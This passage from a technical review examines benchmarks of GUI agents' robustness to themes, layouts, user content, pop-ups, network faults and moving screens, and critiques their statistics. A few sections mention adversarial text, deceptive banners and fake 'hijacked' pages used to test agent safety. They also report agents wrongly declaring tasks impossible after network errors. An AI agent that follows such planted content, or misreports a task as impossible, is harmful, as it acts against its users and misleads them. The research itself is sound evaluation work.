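UI-TARS did much worse under the dark theme only when the screenshots were larger. At 1920 × 1080 pixels, it averaged 69% in the default version and 6% in the dark one. At 1280 × 720, it averaged 63% and 61%. These averages are higher than those in the table, so they probably cover fewer tasks. The researchers suggest that low contrast caused the drop, but the colours are the same at both sizes, so contrast can't be the whole explanation. A tester who tried the dark theme only at the smaller size would have missed the problem. The other versions give no reason to choose that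 size, since UI-TARS does better on them at the larger one.

The recorded actions partly show how runs went wrong. UI-TARS opened an app unrelated to the task in 5% of default runs and 50% of dark-theme runs. It also repeated itself more, with about 2.2 loops per run under the dark theme and 1.2 in the default. Across agents, failed runs averaged 1.5 loops and successful ones 0.2. Looping may be a result of failure rather than its cause, because an agent that is already stuck has more time to repeat itself.

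Counts of invalid actions are harder to interpret. UI-TARS produced 2.1 per run in the default version, 2.6 with adversarial text and 0.7 under the dark theme, where it did worst. Its most common invalid actions included "finished" and "wait", which are commands in UI-TARS's own format. The researchers had to translate that format for their harness, so part of the count probably comes from the translation.

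### Spread within one version and across versions

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p in one version, and the tester scores each run 1 or 0. The variance of those scores is p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. If the tester pools equal numbers of runs from several versions, then

total variance = average of p(1 − p) over the versions + variance of p across the versions

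If an agent's success rate is 0.9 in one version of an app and 0.1 in another, the variance within each version is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The mean rate is 0.5 and each version is 0.4 away from it, so the variance between versions is 0.4² = 0.16. The total variance is 0.25. An agent that succeeds half the time in both versions has the same total, but all of its variance is within versions.

The table adds two tasks from *OpenApps*, calculated from the success rates in all eight versions.

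| | Within versions | Between versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rates of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| UI-TARS removing a saved place | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet forwarding a message | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

UI-TARS removed the saved place in at least 93% of runs on four versions of the app and in at most 20% on the other four. Someone who knew this could avoid the bad versions. Claude's results on its task would be nearly as unpredictable even if every user had the same version.

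Ullrich and colleagues compared standard deviations, which are the square roots of these variances. They conclude that tests on a single fixed version underestimate how much success fluctuates. The direction of that result was partly guaranteed. The variance between versions can't be negative, so the overall spread is always at least as large as the average spread within a version. (It can still be smaller than the spread in one particular version, if that is the only one in which the agent is erratic.)

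The finding is therefore the size of the difference. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the overall standard deviation was more than twice the standard deviation within a fixed version of the app. Doubling a standard deviation quadruples the variance, so on a task with that ratio, differences between versions account for more than three quarters of the total variance.

That share also depends on which versions the tester includes. Ullrich and colleagues gave a dark theme and adversarial text equal weight, although far more people use dark themes than encounter adversarial text. To predict how much an agent's performance would fluctuate in real use, a tester would have to weight each version by how common it is among users.

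### How much chance adds when runs are few

Chance makes measured success rates differ between versions even when the true rates are equal. This inflates the between-version figure by roughly p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true success rate and n is the number of runs per version. Claude's published rates on the forwarding task are consistent with three to ten runs per version. With five runs per version, chance alone would account for about 0.04 of the 0.07 in the table.

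The highest and lowest success rates are even less dependable. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task in each of the eight versions, then with three runs per version there is a 41% chance that at least one version will show 0% and at least one other 100%. For each agent, the researchers list the task whose success rate varied most across versions, and for four of the six agents that rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Picking the most variable of fifteen tasks makes such a range even more likely.

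Averages over all the tasks are more reliable. At three runs per task, UI-TARS's drop from 41% to 5% is more than four times its standard error, and Kimi-VL's drop from 21% to 2% in German is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop.

Claude's 13-point range, by contrast, could be due to chance. With three runs per task, the variation in its default-version results implies a standard error of nearly five points for each average, and chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest of eight such averages about 13 points apart. If there were actually eight runs per task, that gap would typically be about eight points. GPT-4o's six-point range is also no wider than chance could produce. The experiment is good evidence that changes to appearance and content can sharply reduce the success of small models, but weak evidence that they affect the average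 success of the two strongest models.

### Newer agents and larger changes

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet are now old, and later tests mostly involve other kinds of change. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell by about four points on the altered OSWorld desktops described above. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) tested four agents on 48 visual variants of five real websites. Background colour and an item's size and position strongly influenced what the agents did, while font styling and text colour had little effect. That fits the *OpenApps* results, where the handwriting font did little harm.

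In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, based on web design from different eras. The tasks and data stay the same, but the search box may move to the bottom of the page, or a table of contents may disappear. Agents working from screenshots were vulnerable to these changes, and agents reading the page as text became brittle after training on a single version. Training on several versions, with a method that also taught planning and memory, raised one small model's score from 20.4% to 37.7%.

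In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) replaced the entire app. They paired 100 Android tasks with 52 apps in ten categories, keeping each task's instruction and condition for success the same across apps. For example, "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM" requires an enabled alarm at that time, whichever clock app the agent uses. In each category, they compared the app or apps from AndroidWorld, a common test of phone agents, with other apps in that category.

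Eleven agents averaged 38.7% on the AndroidWorld apps and 27.3% on the others. On tasks taken from AndroidWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.1% to 52.1% and GPT-5.1 from 60.4% to 41.8%. Chance doesn't explain these differences, since the gap was 15.6, 15.3 and 18.6 points in three seeded runs, which the researchers compared separately for five categories.

Tran and colleagues observe that models with high scores on the original apps lose the most. This holds in percentage points, but much less in relative terms. Gemini lost 36% of its original success rate on the inherited tasks, compared with 29% for the average of all 13 systems tested. GUI-Owl-7B, which started at only 31.6%, lost 38%.

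Some of the loss may come from the new apps being harder to use. The researchers kept a task only if a person could complete it in that app, but it may take more steps in one app than in another, and the step limit is the same for all. Agents may also be more familiar with the original apps, because developers have tuned several agents on AndroidWorld. Newly written tasks showed almost the same drop, from 45.2% to 31.4%, which is evidence against memorised tasks as the cause, but familiarity with the apps could still explain it. Whatever the cause, a high score in one calendar app is poor evidence of success in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 are behind the leading agents of late 2026, whose scores may drop less.

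### The same request on different people's phones

Stored content varies between users of the same app. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, October 2026) introduced PAIR, a method that fills simulated phone apps with content chosen to suit a user's interests but leaves the apps' structure and controls unchanged. For example, one user's Reddit feed might be full of gardening posts and another's full of football posts.

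The test has ten invented users and ten apps, including Spotify, Reddit and WeChat. Each app has three tasks, and each task has four versions. The target is either an item that all users have or one from the user's own content, and the instruction either names the target or describes it indirectly. This makes 120 task conditions per user and 1,200 runs per agent.

Six agents had average success rates between 47.5% and 53.7%, but they completed only 16.7% to 25.8% of conditions for all ten users, a measure Park and colleagues call the all-success rate. Differences between users seem to reduce agents' success substantially.

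But they report only one run for each user and condition. Even if the content made no difference, the all-success rate would be pass^10, which is normally below the average success rate. The following table compares the all-success rate with repeated runs on OSWorld, where nothing changed between runs.

| | Average success | Success every time | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, mean of six agents, ten users | 50.0% | 21.4% | 57% |
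| PAIR, Qwen3-VL-8B, ten users | 47.5% | 22.5% | 53% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5 in Agent S3, ten runs | 62.6% | about 36% | 42% |
| OSWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B, three runs | 29.3% | 16.6% | 43% |

The two Qwen3-VL-8B rows are the most comparable because both come from runs at temperature 0. On OSWorld, the model lost 43% of its average success over three identical runs, and seven more runs could only have increased the loss. If its runs on the simulated phones varied as much, ordinary variation could produce the whole gap in PAIR.

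Repeated runs may well vary less in a simulated app that starts from a stored state, because it probably avoids many of the changing clocks, notifications and slow pages that Yang and colleagues found on desktops. If each agent repeated itself exactly for a given user, the entire gap would come from the users' content. With one run per user, the data give no estimate of the variance within a version, so they fit both this extreme and the opposite one, where the entire gap comes from variation between runs. Running each condition ten times for the same user would separate the two causes. If the agent then succeeded in all ten runs on about 22% of conditions, the other users' content would have added nothing to the gap.

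Average success rates for individual users give some evidence that content does matter. Over the six agents, the ten users' rates ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%, with 720 runs per user. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of less than six points between the highest and lowest, compared with the 9.3 observed. For targets that all users share, the gap was 6.9 points, but there were half as many runs, and chance could typically produce a gap of up to about eight. For personal targets, the gap was 13.6 points, but each user asks for a different item, so the tasks differ as well as the screens.

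Some of those differences may also be unfair to the agent, because an indirect instruction such as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas" might describe one post in one user's feed and two in another's. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic review doesn't guarantee that each instruction has only one interpretation, and they scored the doubtful cases along with the rest.

Agents' step completion rate was 12 percentage points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that are the same for everyone. This shows where runs fail, but it doesn't measure how results vary between users, because the steps on the two kinds of screen can differ in difficulty. For any user, finding one item in a list of twenty is harder than pressing a tab.

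A common mistake on those screens was choosing the wrong item. In one run on Reddit, the agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling further to find the right one. In another, on the video site Bilibili, the agent chose the wrong video although the right one was already visible. In both runs, the instruction gave the exact title. These errors were more frequent before the target came into view and with personal targets.

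Park and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with training. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on demonstrations, which raised its average success from 47.5% to 55.1% but lowered its all-success rate from 22.5% to 20.0%. Their method, RePAIR, then ran the same request twice for each of two training users and rewarded runs that completed more of the steps on user-specific screens than the other runs in the group. Average success rose to 64.5% and the all-success rate to 27.5%.

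The second gain is nine conditions out of 120. By McNemar's test, it would be significant only if no more than 21 conditions changed in total, counting both gains and losses. The gap between the average success rate and the all-success rate widened from 25 points in the original model to 37, so the training improved ability more clearly than consistency. Training excluded the ten test users, but the researchers chose the training tasks using earlier agents' results on those users, which may have inflated the result.

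### Testing one click at a time

A whole run may fail because the agent misread the instruction, planned badly or missed a click. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) isolates missed clicks by giving a model one screenshot and one instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button". The answer counts as correct if the click lands inside the right element. The 390 test steps come from archived web pages.

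The test used the unchanged page and three altered versions: one with new styles and reordered buttons, one at 70% zoom, and one with smaller text. It ran three related 7-billion-parameter models in four settings each, which gives 4,680 before-and-after pairs for every change.

| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Answers that changed | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
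| New styles and button order | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

Zoom and new styles changed nearly the same number of answers, but zoom significantly reduced performance in nine of twelve comparisons, while new styles did so in only one. After a redesign, a user could therefore see an agent behave differently even if its average performance had barely changed.

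Some answers might also have changed even if the page had not. The paper contains two evaluations of UI-TARS that appear to be the same test. Average accuracy on the original pages was 63.0% in one and 63.3% in the other, and the zoom comparison produced 248 and 238 changed answers, respectively. The similar totals suggest that ordinary variation between runs was small, although individual clicks could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

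The wording of the instruction affected accuracy far more than the look of the page. When Wang and colleagues replaced the element's name with its position, as in "the button above 'Email'", accuracy fell from 91.0% to 35.0% for UI-TARS and by 27 and 42 points for the other two models. Tests with named buttons would miss this weakness, though it isn't a robustness loss in the sense used here, because the instruction changed.

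These tests take few resources to run and show exactly which click failed, but they don't show how errors build up over a task. Under zoom, UI-TARS's accuracy on named elements fell from 91.0% to 84.9%. If a task needed ten such clicks, with independent errors and no way to recover, the success rate would fall from 39% to 19%. A real agent can reduce this loss by noticing a wrong page and going back. It can also start repeating itself, which a test on a single screenshot can't detect.

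UI-TARS scored 2.4 points lower at clicking named elements when Wang and colleagues changed the styles, and 36 points lower on whole tasks when Ullrich and colleagues switched their apps to a dark theme. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the styles and pages were different. In half of the dark-theme runs, the agent also ended up in an app unrelated to the task, an error that can't occur in a one-click test.

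## Adding pop-ups, interruptions and faults

Pop-ups, incoming calls and error pages interrupt an agent's task, whereas a dark theme or a new layout changes what the agent sees but leaves the app responding normally. The agent has to deal with the interruption and then return to its task, sometimes from an unexpected screen. Most tests of this ability compare runs in which researchers add disturbances with runs in which they don't.

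### Still screens and live interruptions

The simplest tests use recorded screenshots. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,318 tasks built from recordings of people using 392 websites and Windows programs. In 200 of the tasks, a click has no effect, a page keeps loading, the network drops, or a login page, CAPTCHA, advertisement or cookie notice appears. The model sees one screenshot at a time and chooses an action. It passes a task only if every action and click position matches the recording.

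UI-TARS passed 21.6% of a sample of ordinary tasks and 4.7% of the abnormal ones. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap between them isn't a robustness loss in the sense used here. The abnormal tasks can also require extra actions, namely waiting and asking a person for help. An agent would fail if it got past a pop-up by a different route from the one the person took in the recording, and a wrong click never leads to a wrong screen.

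*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts agents while they operate live Android apps. It reads the text on the screen before each step and shows a dialog when certain words appear. In a map app, for example, it asks for permission to use the phone's location if the screen contains at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine". Accepting sends the agent to the settings page and refusing closes the app, so the agent must return to the app in either case. Other interruptions include low-battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi, crashes and update prompts.

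The test has 152 tasks in seven apps. Interruptions lowered the success rate of five models by an average of 17.5 percentage points. For each model, the researchers also took the tasks it passed in a clean run and reported the percentage it passed again when interrupted. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those percentages.

| | Clean | Interrupted | Tasks passed only clean | Tasks passed only interrupted |
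|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 55 | 5 |

A low-battery warning is unlikely to help an agent, so run-to-run variation probably explains the 22 tasks that GPT-4o passed only when interrupted. The same variation should have caused roughly as many failures among the 35 tasks that it passed only without interruptions, which leaves about 13 failures caused by the interruptions. GPT-4o's drop isn't significant (McNemar's statistic is 13²/57, or 3.0), but the drops of the other four models are.

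Some dialogs could be closed, while others offered only a button that started a detour, such as "Install Now". Qwen2.5-VL still passed 96% of the tasks it had passed in clean runs when the dialog could be closed, but 41% when it forced a detour. For AgentCPM, the same measure fell from 82% to 9%. These two models could usually recognise and close a pop-up, but they often failed to return to the task after a detour.

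GPT-4o made a related mistake when a shopping app crashed after the model had typed a book title into the search box. The model reopened the app and pressed the search button without retyping the title, apparently because its record of earlier steps still listed the title as entered.

### Faults in the connection

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, introduced faults between the agent and the website by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests and responses. The proxy can pass a page on unchanged, delay it or replace it with an error message. The method works with existing web benchmarks because neither the agent nor the website needs any changes.

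The researchers tested GPT-4o agents on 660 tasks from WebArena and 112 from REAL, which both use imitation websites, and on 643 from WebVoyager, which uses live ones. A person would normally get past the injected errors by reloading the page. In a second set of runs, the researchers instructed the agent to do this in its prompt.

| Success rate | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to reload | Server error | Server error, told to reload |
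|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

The "no fault" runs also went through the proxy, with its faults switched off. This controls for the proxy's own effect, which was to make runs about 10% slower. Success was about the same with and without the proxy, so the losses come from the faults.

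Many agents gave up. Under network errors, the average WebArena run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2, as agents reported that the task was impossible. The instruction to reload restored nearly all the lost success on WebVoyager but didn't help with network errors on REAL. A short addition to the prompt can therefore change how robust the same model appears, at least on some sites.

### Forty-two kinds of disturbance

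*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a wider range of disturbances than those three tests. It has 172 website tasks, 35 Android tasks and 42 kinds of disturbance in four classes. The last column gives the relative loss in pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three runs.

| Class | What it affects | Examples | Loss in pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
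| Temporal | When information arrives | Slow page, sudden redirect, incoming call | 35.3% |
| Logical | What the interface seems to mean | Misleading or contradictory labels | 26.7% |
| Behavioral | How the interface responds to actions | Controls that respond unexpectedly | 23.1% |
| Visual | What the agent sees | Cookie banner, tiny text, very small close button | 16.0% |

*AndroidReality* (2026) uses a different scheme for phones and traces each failure to a stage of the loop between the agent and its environment.

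Wu and colleagues saved complete copies of real pages, from sites such as Amazon and the BBC, and added code that disturbs them by drawing a pop-up, delaying loading or redirecting the browser. They served the clean and disturbed copies in the same way. For phones, they edited the source code of five open-source apps and built clean and disturbed versions. Every agent on a platform therefore gets the same pair of tasks, and a site's owner can't change the pages during the experiment.

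Saved pages have a drawback. Clicking "Add to Cart" often produces an error because there is no shop behind the page. GPT-5.5 therefore judges each run from its recorded steps and gives credit for the right final action, whatever the page does next. (A later section covers the errors of such judges.)

The researchers tested seven agent frameworks, harnesses that read the screen and act on it in different ways. Five work on websites: Claude Computer Use, Browser-Use, OpenManus, Self-Operating Computer and the agent from WebVoyager. The other two, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, operate phones. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and all the others on GPT-5.5, so most of the differences between agents come from the harness. Each agent made three clean and three disturbed runs of every task it was compatible with, each run taking up to ten steps.

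### Whether the tasks stayed solvable

Four members of the research team tried a sample of the disturbed tasks to find any that the disturbance made impossible, so that the team could revise or drop them. They completed every sampled task within ten steps. The team also inspected representative pages and apps to confirm that each disturbance appeared as intended and didn't break anything else.

These checks covered only a sample of the 207 tasks, and some of the disturbances may not be valid tests of robustness. One shows a loading error that blocks the requested page. Another offers a retry button that keeps leading back to the same error. If the agent has no other way to reach the page, it will fail however robust it is.

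*ENVS* (2026) deals with this problem through rules. It adds 153 scripts to OSWorld that imitate a second person using the desktop, for example by taking notes or opening folders. A script may not type or click in a window it hasn't opened, and it may not touch any file the checking script uses. The agent must also be able to recover within a few ordinary actions. A reader can verify the first two rules from the scripts, but someone has to attempt the recovery to confirm the third.

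In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent misled by a deceptive banner might still have passed if it had been allowed 20 steps. The agent had to find a white dress in an online shop. It clicked the banner, landed on the wrong page, and spent several steps searching the page's source code. It then returned to the shop and entered the right search, but ran out of steps before it could report a dress.

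A ten-step limit also allows some agents more actions than others, because a step is one cycle of the agent's own framework and some frameworks perform several actions per cycle.

### Losses by agent and by class

All seven agents' pass@3 scores fell, with relative losses ranging from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent. Self-Operating Computer had the highest score in both conditions, falling from 85.6% to 71.4%, while WebVoyager's agent fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. None of these four scores equals a whole number of tasks out of 172, so the agents were evidently not all scored on the full set.

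OpenManus's loss was small partly because it reads text from its tools and receives no screenshots, so a blurred page or an odd font doesn't change its input. Its loss from visual disturbances was 6.2%, compared with 41.4% for Browser-Use, which uses both screenshots and the page's code.

The two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each completed 14 of 35 tasks (40.0%) in clean runs. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine (25.7%) and AppAgent three (8.6%). The published losses for visual disturbances imply that eight of each agent's original 14 tasks were tested with visual disturbances, and that Mobile-Agent-E still completed seven of those and AppAgent three. The other six involved disturbances from calls, notifications or the keyboard. Mobile-Agent-E still completed two of them and AppAgent none.

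AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-E had equal clean scores, but their scores under disturbance differed by only six tasks. By McNemar's test, that difference would be significant only if AppAgent had passed at most one disturbed task that Mobile-Agent-E failed.

The ranking of the four classes is also less certain than it looks, because the averages combine websites and phones, and phone agents had larger losses than most web agents. Calls and notifications, which count as temporal disturbances, eliminated every success on the phone tasks, and no phone task included a logical disturbance. Temporal disturbances might therefore have ranked lower if the researchers had tested only websites.

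Results for individual kinds of disturbance are even less reliable. The paper lists 39 kinds for websites, which leaves an average of four or five tasks for each. Losses for each kind ranged from almost nothing to 100%, but chance alone can produce a wide range in samples this small.

Wu and colleagues also scored safety, the share of runs in which the agent took none of the listed unsafe actions and caused none of the listed consequences, such as reaching a page with the words "You are hijacked". Safety fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use, from 100% to 80.0% for Mobile-Agent-E and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent.

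The test itself causes part of this fall, because a clean page has no deceptive banner to click. The disturbed score is therefore more informative than the difference. AppAgent did something unsafe in nearly half of its disturbed runs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their logical disturbances are close to deliberate deception, so the safety scores partly measure resistance to tricks rather than everyday nuisances.

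### How the choice of metric changes the loss

Wu and colleagues chose pass@3 to estimate what an agent can do despite random variation, but the metric can hide a large rise in failures when it is used to measure robustness.

Suppose a disturbance lowers an agent's chance of success on each task from 0.9 to 0.5, and the runs are independent. If p is the chance of success in one run, pass@3 is 1 − (1 − p)³ and pass^3 is p³.

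| | Clean | Disturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.900 | 0.500 | 44% |
| pass@3 | 0.999 | 0.875 | 12% |
| pass^3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 83% |

The choice of metric can even reverse the ranking of two agents. If the first agent fell only to 0.6, it would lose 6% in pass@3 and 70% in pass^3. A second agent might always succeed on 90% of the tasks in clean runs and on 80% when disturbed, and always fail on the rest. It would lose 11% by either metric. The first agent is therefore more robust than the second by pass@3 but less robust by pass^3.

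The published losses therefore don't show how much reliability the agents lost. Self-Operating Computer's pass@3 fell by 16.6%. If it either always succeeded or always failed on each task, its pass^3 would also have fallen by 16.6%. If instead its chance of success was the same on every task, that chance must have fallen from about 0.48 to 0.34, and pass^3 would have fallen by 63%. The real figure could lie outside this range, for instance if the disturbances turned many tasks it always solved into tasks it solved once in three runs. Wu and colleagues could calculate pass^3 from the verdicts they already have.

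### Measuring how far a run changes course

A disturbance can change what an agent does without changing whether it succeeds. To measure this, Wu and colleagues define the action difference rate, or ADR, which is based on a standard measure of errors in speech recognition. They describe each step by the screen before the action, the action and the screen after it, ignoring details that don't matter to the task. GPT-5.5 then lines up the clean and disturbed runs and counts the smallest number of edits that would turn one into the other:

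ADR = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of clean-run steps the agent replaced with different ones in the disturbed run, D the number it skipped, I the number of steps it added, and N the number of steps in the clean run. If an agent takes one extra step to close a cookie banner and then repeats the four steps of its clean run, the ADR is 1/4.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent opened a page of search results in the clean run and reported an answer of 100 calories. In the disturbed run, it typed the query into a fake search box, tried again, landed on the "hijacked" page, went back, and reported that it had found nothing. In the paper's condensed version of the two runs, two steps differ and two are extra, so the ADR is 4/2, or 2.

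An agent can have a high ADR and still succeed often. Self-Operating Computer had both the highest average ADR (1.34) and the highest success under disturbance, while AppAgent had the lowest of both, with an average ADR of 0.79. An agent that stops immediately gets an ADR of about 1, because all the clean steps are missing, while one that makes several detours and then succeeds can score well above 1. Visual disturbances caused the smallest loss of success but the highest ADR, 1.15.

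The mean ADR was still 0.81 when both the clean and the disturbed run succeeded. Two equally long runs with no steps in common have an ADR of 1, so these successful pairs apparently had little in common. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that disturbances substantially change what agents do even when the outcome stays the same.

That conclusion needs a control that the paper doesn't report, the mean ADR between pairs of successful clean runs of the same task, because clean runs can also differ, as the repeated runs on OSWorld showed. If that mean were 0.7, the disturbances would account for only about 0.1 of the 0.81; if it were 0.2, they would account for about 0.6. Each task already has three clean runs, so this control would require more judging but no new runs.

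The control would also reveal whether the judge is too strict, because a judge that missed equivalent steps would give high ADR values to clean pairs too. The researchers tested ADR by deleting, inserting and replacing steps in recordings they had made, and the computed values matched the known number of edits. This confirms that the counting works, but not that GPT-5.5 correctly matches equivalent steps that were performed differently in real runs.

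The mildest disturbances give a hint of the missing figure, the usual difference between clean runs. With a heavy shadow behind the text, the mean ADR between successful runs was 0.24, far below 0.81. If the shadow had no effect on the agents, all of that 0.24 would be ordinary variation. But it is one of the lowest values among 42 kinds of disturbance and probably comes from only a handful of tasks, so the usual difference may well be larger.

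### Deviations and loops within a run

An agent's run can be compared with a map of known valid routes instead of a single clean run. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, built such maps for ten phone apps, including TikTok and the map app Amap. Their benchmark, GraceBench, contains 2,909 screens and 3,116 observed transitions between them. For each of 169 tasks, the researchers marked the start, the goal and the valid routes they knew of, so agents can take different routes to the goal without penalty. The maps are incomplete, however, so an agent may lose credit for taking a valid route that isn't listed.

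Eleven models attempted each task once with a brief instruction and once with step-by-step directions, on real phones and without any added disturbances. An AI evaluator compared video of each step with the map and labelled the step as on the path, without effect, off the path or a return to it. The benchmark uses three main measures of stability:

- The deviation rate is the share of steps that leave the valid routes, not counting waiting or declaring the task complete.
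- The loop burden is the share of steps spent in repeated, useless cycles, calculated only for runs that contain a loop.
- Recovery ability gives each departure a score of 1 divided by the number of steps until the agent returns, or 0 if it never does, and averages the scores.

If an agent leaves the path twice, returning after two steps the first time and not returning at all the second time, its recovery ability is (1/2 + 0)/2, or 0.25.

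Of the 3,718 runs, 1,294 succeeded, and 51.2% of those contained at least one deviation or loop. In 126 successful runs, the agent stayed on valid routes but still looped for a while. Since agents deviate or loop this often without added disturbances, two clean runs of the same task probably often differ, which makes the missing control for ADR more important. GraceBench can't supply that control, because each model attempted each version of a task only once.

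These measures can also detect changes that success rates miss. The models succeeded 655 times with brief instructions and 639 times with detailed ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the deviation rate was about five points higher with brief instructions, and nearly five points higher even among the 426 pairs where both attempts succeeded.

The deviation rate also ranks models consistently across different sets of tasks. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split the tasks into two halves and ranked the models on each, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.95 with detailed instructions and 0.92 with brief ones. The correlations for recovery ability were lower, at 0.60 and 0.85 respectively. These figures don't measure consistency across repeated runs of the same task.

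Agents that return to the path quickly succeed more often, but most still fail. In a comparison matched by task, instruction and progress, agents that returned within three steps succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 13% for those that didn't. Of the 1,301 runs in which the agent recovered from every departure, only 31% succeeded.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9%, but the lowest recovery ability, 0.45 with detailed instructions. With the same instructions, UI-TARS succeeded on only 10.1% of the tasks but had a recovery ability of 0.60. This doesn't mean that UI-TARS is better at correcting mistakes, because many of its mistakes may have been easy to undo. It left the path in 51% of its steps, compared with 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have gone wrong mainly in difficult places. A fair comparison would start both agents from the same wrong screen, which can be done with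 an injected redirect.

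## Interfaces that move or load while the agent decides

Slow pages, sudden redirects and other timing disturbances caused the largest average losses in the RealGUINoise test described above. Success rates don't show whether an agent failed because it overlooked a change, acted on an old screenshot or was too slow. To separate these causes, *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) introduces ChronotopeGym, a set of five small tasks on screens that keep changing while the model works.

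In one task, the agent has to click a balloon that drifts across the screen. In another, it has to click a button in a notification before the notification disappears. Other tasks require it to type a four-digit code that may change, press a "Continue" button that a banner may push down the page, and buy or sell according to a simulated price chart whose signal may reverse. The test scores each action against the state of the screen when the application receives it.

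### Four events and four ways to fail

Suppose a balloon drifts right at 16 pixels per second. The harness takes a screenshot, the model spends 5.3 seconds choosing where to click, and the harness sends the click. By then the balloon has moved about 85 pixels. In an example from Chen and Wang, a click that was correct for the screenshot missed the balloon by 84 pixels.

They record the times of four events. The environment change is the moment something relevant happens on the screen, such as the balloon moving. Observation is the moment a new screenshot becomes available to the agent. Commitment is the moment after which the agent can no longer alter its action, and receipt is the moment the application receives it. The balloon click can fail in four ways, depending on the order of these events.

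| Failure | What happens to the balloon click | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The balloon appears and leaves between two screenshots, so the agent never sees it | Watching the screen continuously |
| Stale | A newer screenshot arrives before commitment, but the agent still aims at the old position | Correcting the pending click from the newest screenshot |
| Invalidated | The position is right at commitment, but the balloon moves away before the click arrives | Delivering the click faster |
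| Late | The click arrives after the time limit | Responding sooner |

Total response time doesn't distinguish these failures. In two runs of the notification task, the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the screenshot and failed. In one run, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click, so faster delivery could have prevented the failure. In the other, the notification vanished before the agent committed, but its latest screenshot still showed the notification, so more frequent screenshots could have helped.

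### Paused, Replay and Live

ChronotopeGym runs each task under three conditions. In Paused, the task stops while the model thinks. In Live, the task keeps running, and the action must be correct when it arrives. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in Live, at the same times, but the test still accepts an action that was correct for the first screenshot.

Comparing Paused with Replay isolates the effect of seeing a changing screen. If an agent succeeds in Paused and fails in Replay, the changing screen caused the failure, because the agent's original answer would still have counted. Comparing Replay with Live isolates the effect of the task moving on, because the agent sees the same things at the same times in both. A tester who ran only Paused and Live couldn't tell which of the two effects had caused a drop in performance.

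Chen and Wang included an agent in a timing experiment only if it could do the task in Paused runs, and they ran each experiment with 100 random seeds. In the notification task, an agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds to respond to a notification that lasted four seconds. It chose the right target and succeeded in every Paused and Replay run, but in none of the Live runs.

Success also fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live on the balloon and trading tasks, although the agent met the deadline. The balloon was moving at 8 pixels per second and was no longer where the screenshot showed it when the agent acted. The trading signal reversed after two seconds, so the order was wrong by the time it arrived.

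To confirm that old positions caused the missed balloon clicks, the researchers kept the model call, commitment time and receipt time the same and changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. At balloon speeds of 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, clicks using coordinates from the first screenshot always missed, while those using coordinates from the latest one always hit.

Simple geometry predicts these all-or-nothing results. If the balloon moves further during the agent's response than the distance from its centre to its edge, a click aimed at its old centre always misses. The 100 seeds therefore confirm the mechanism, but they don't measure how often agents fail this way in ordinary software. An agent that decides from its first screenshot was also almost certain to score perfectly in Replay, because later screenshots can't affect its decision. Replay is more informative for agents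 that keep observing the screen while they decide.

### Keeping, restarting or updating an action

If the screen changes while the model is thinking, the harness can use the resulting action unchanged, run the model again on a newer screenshot, or update only the outdated part of the action, such as the coordinates of a click or the digits of a code. Chen and Wang compared these options using Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives successes in 100 Live runs.

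| | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
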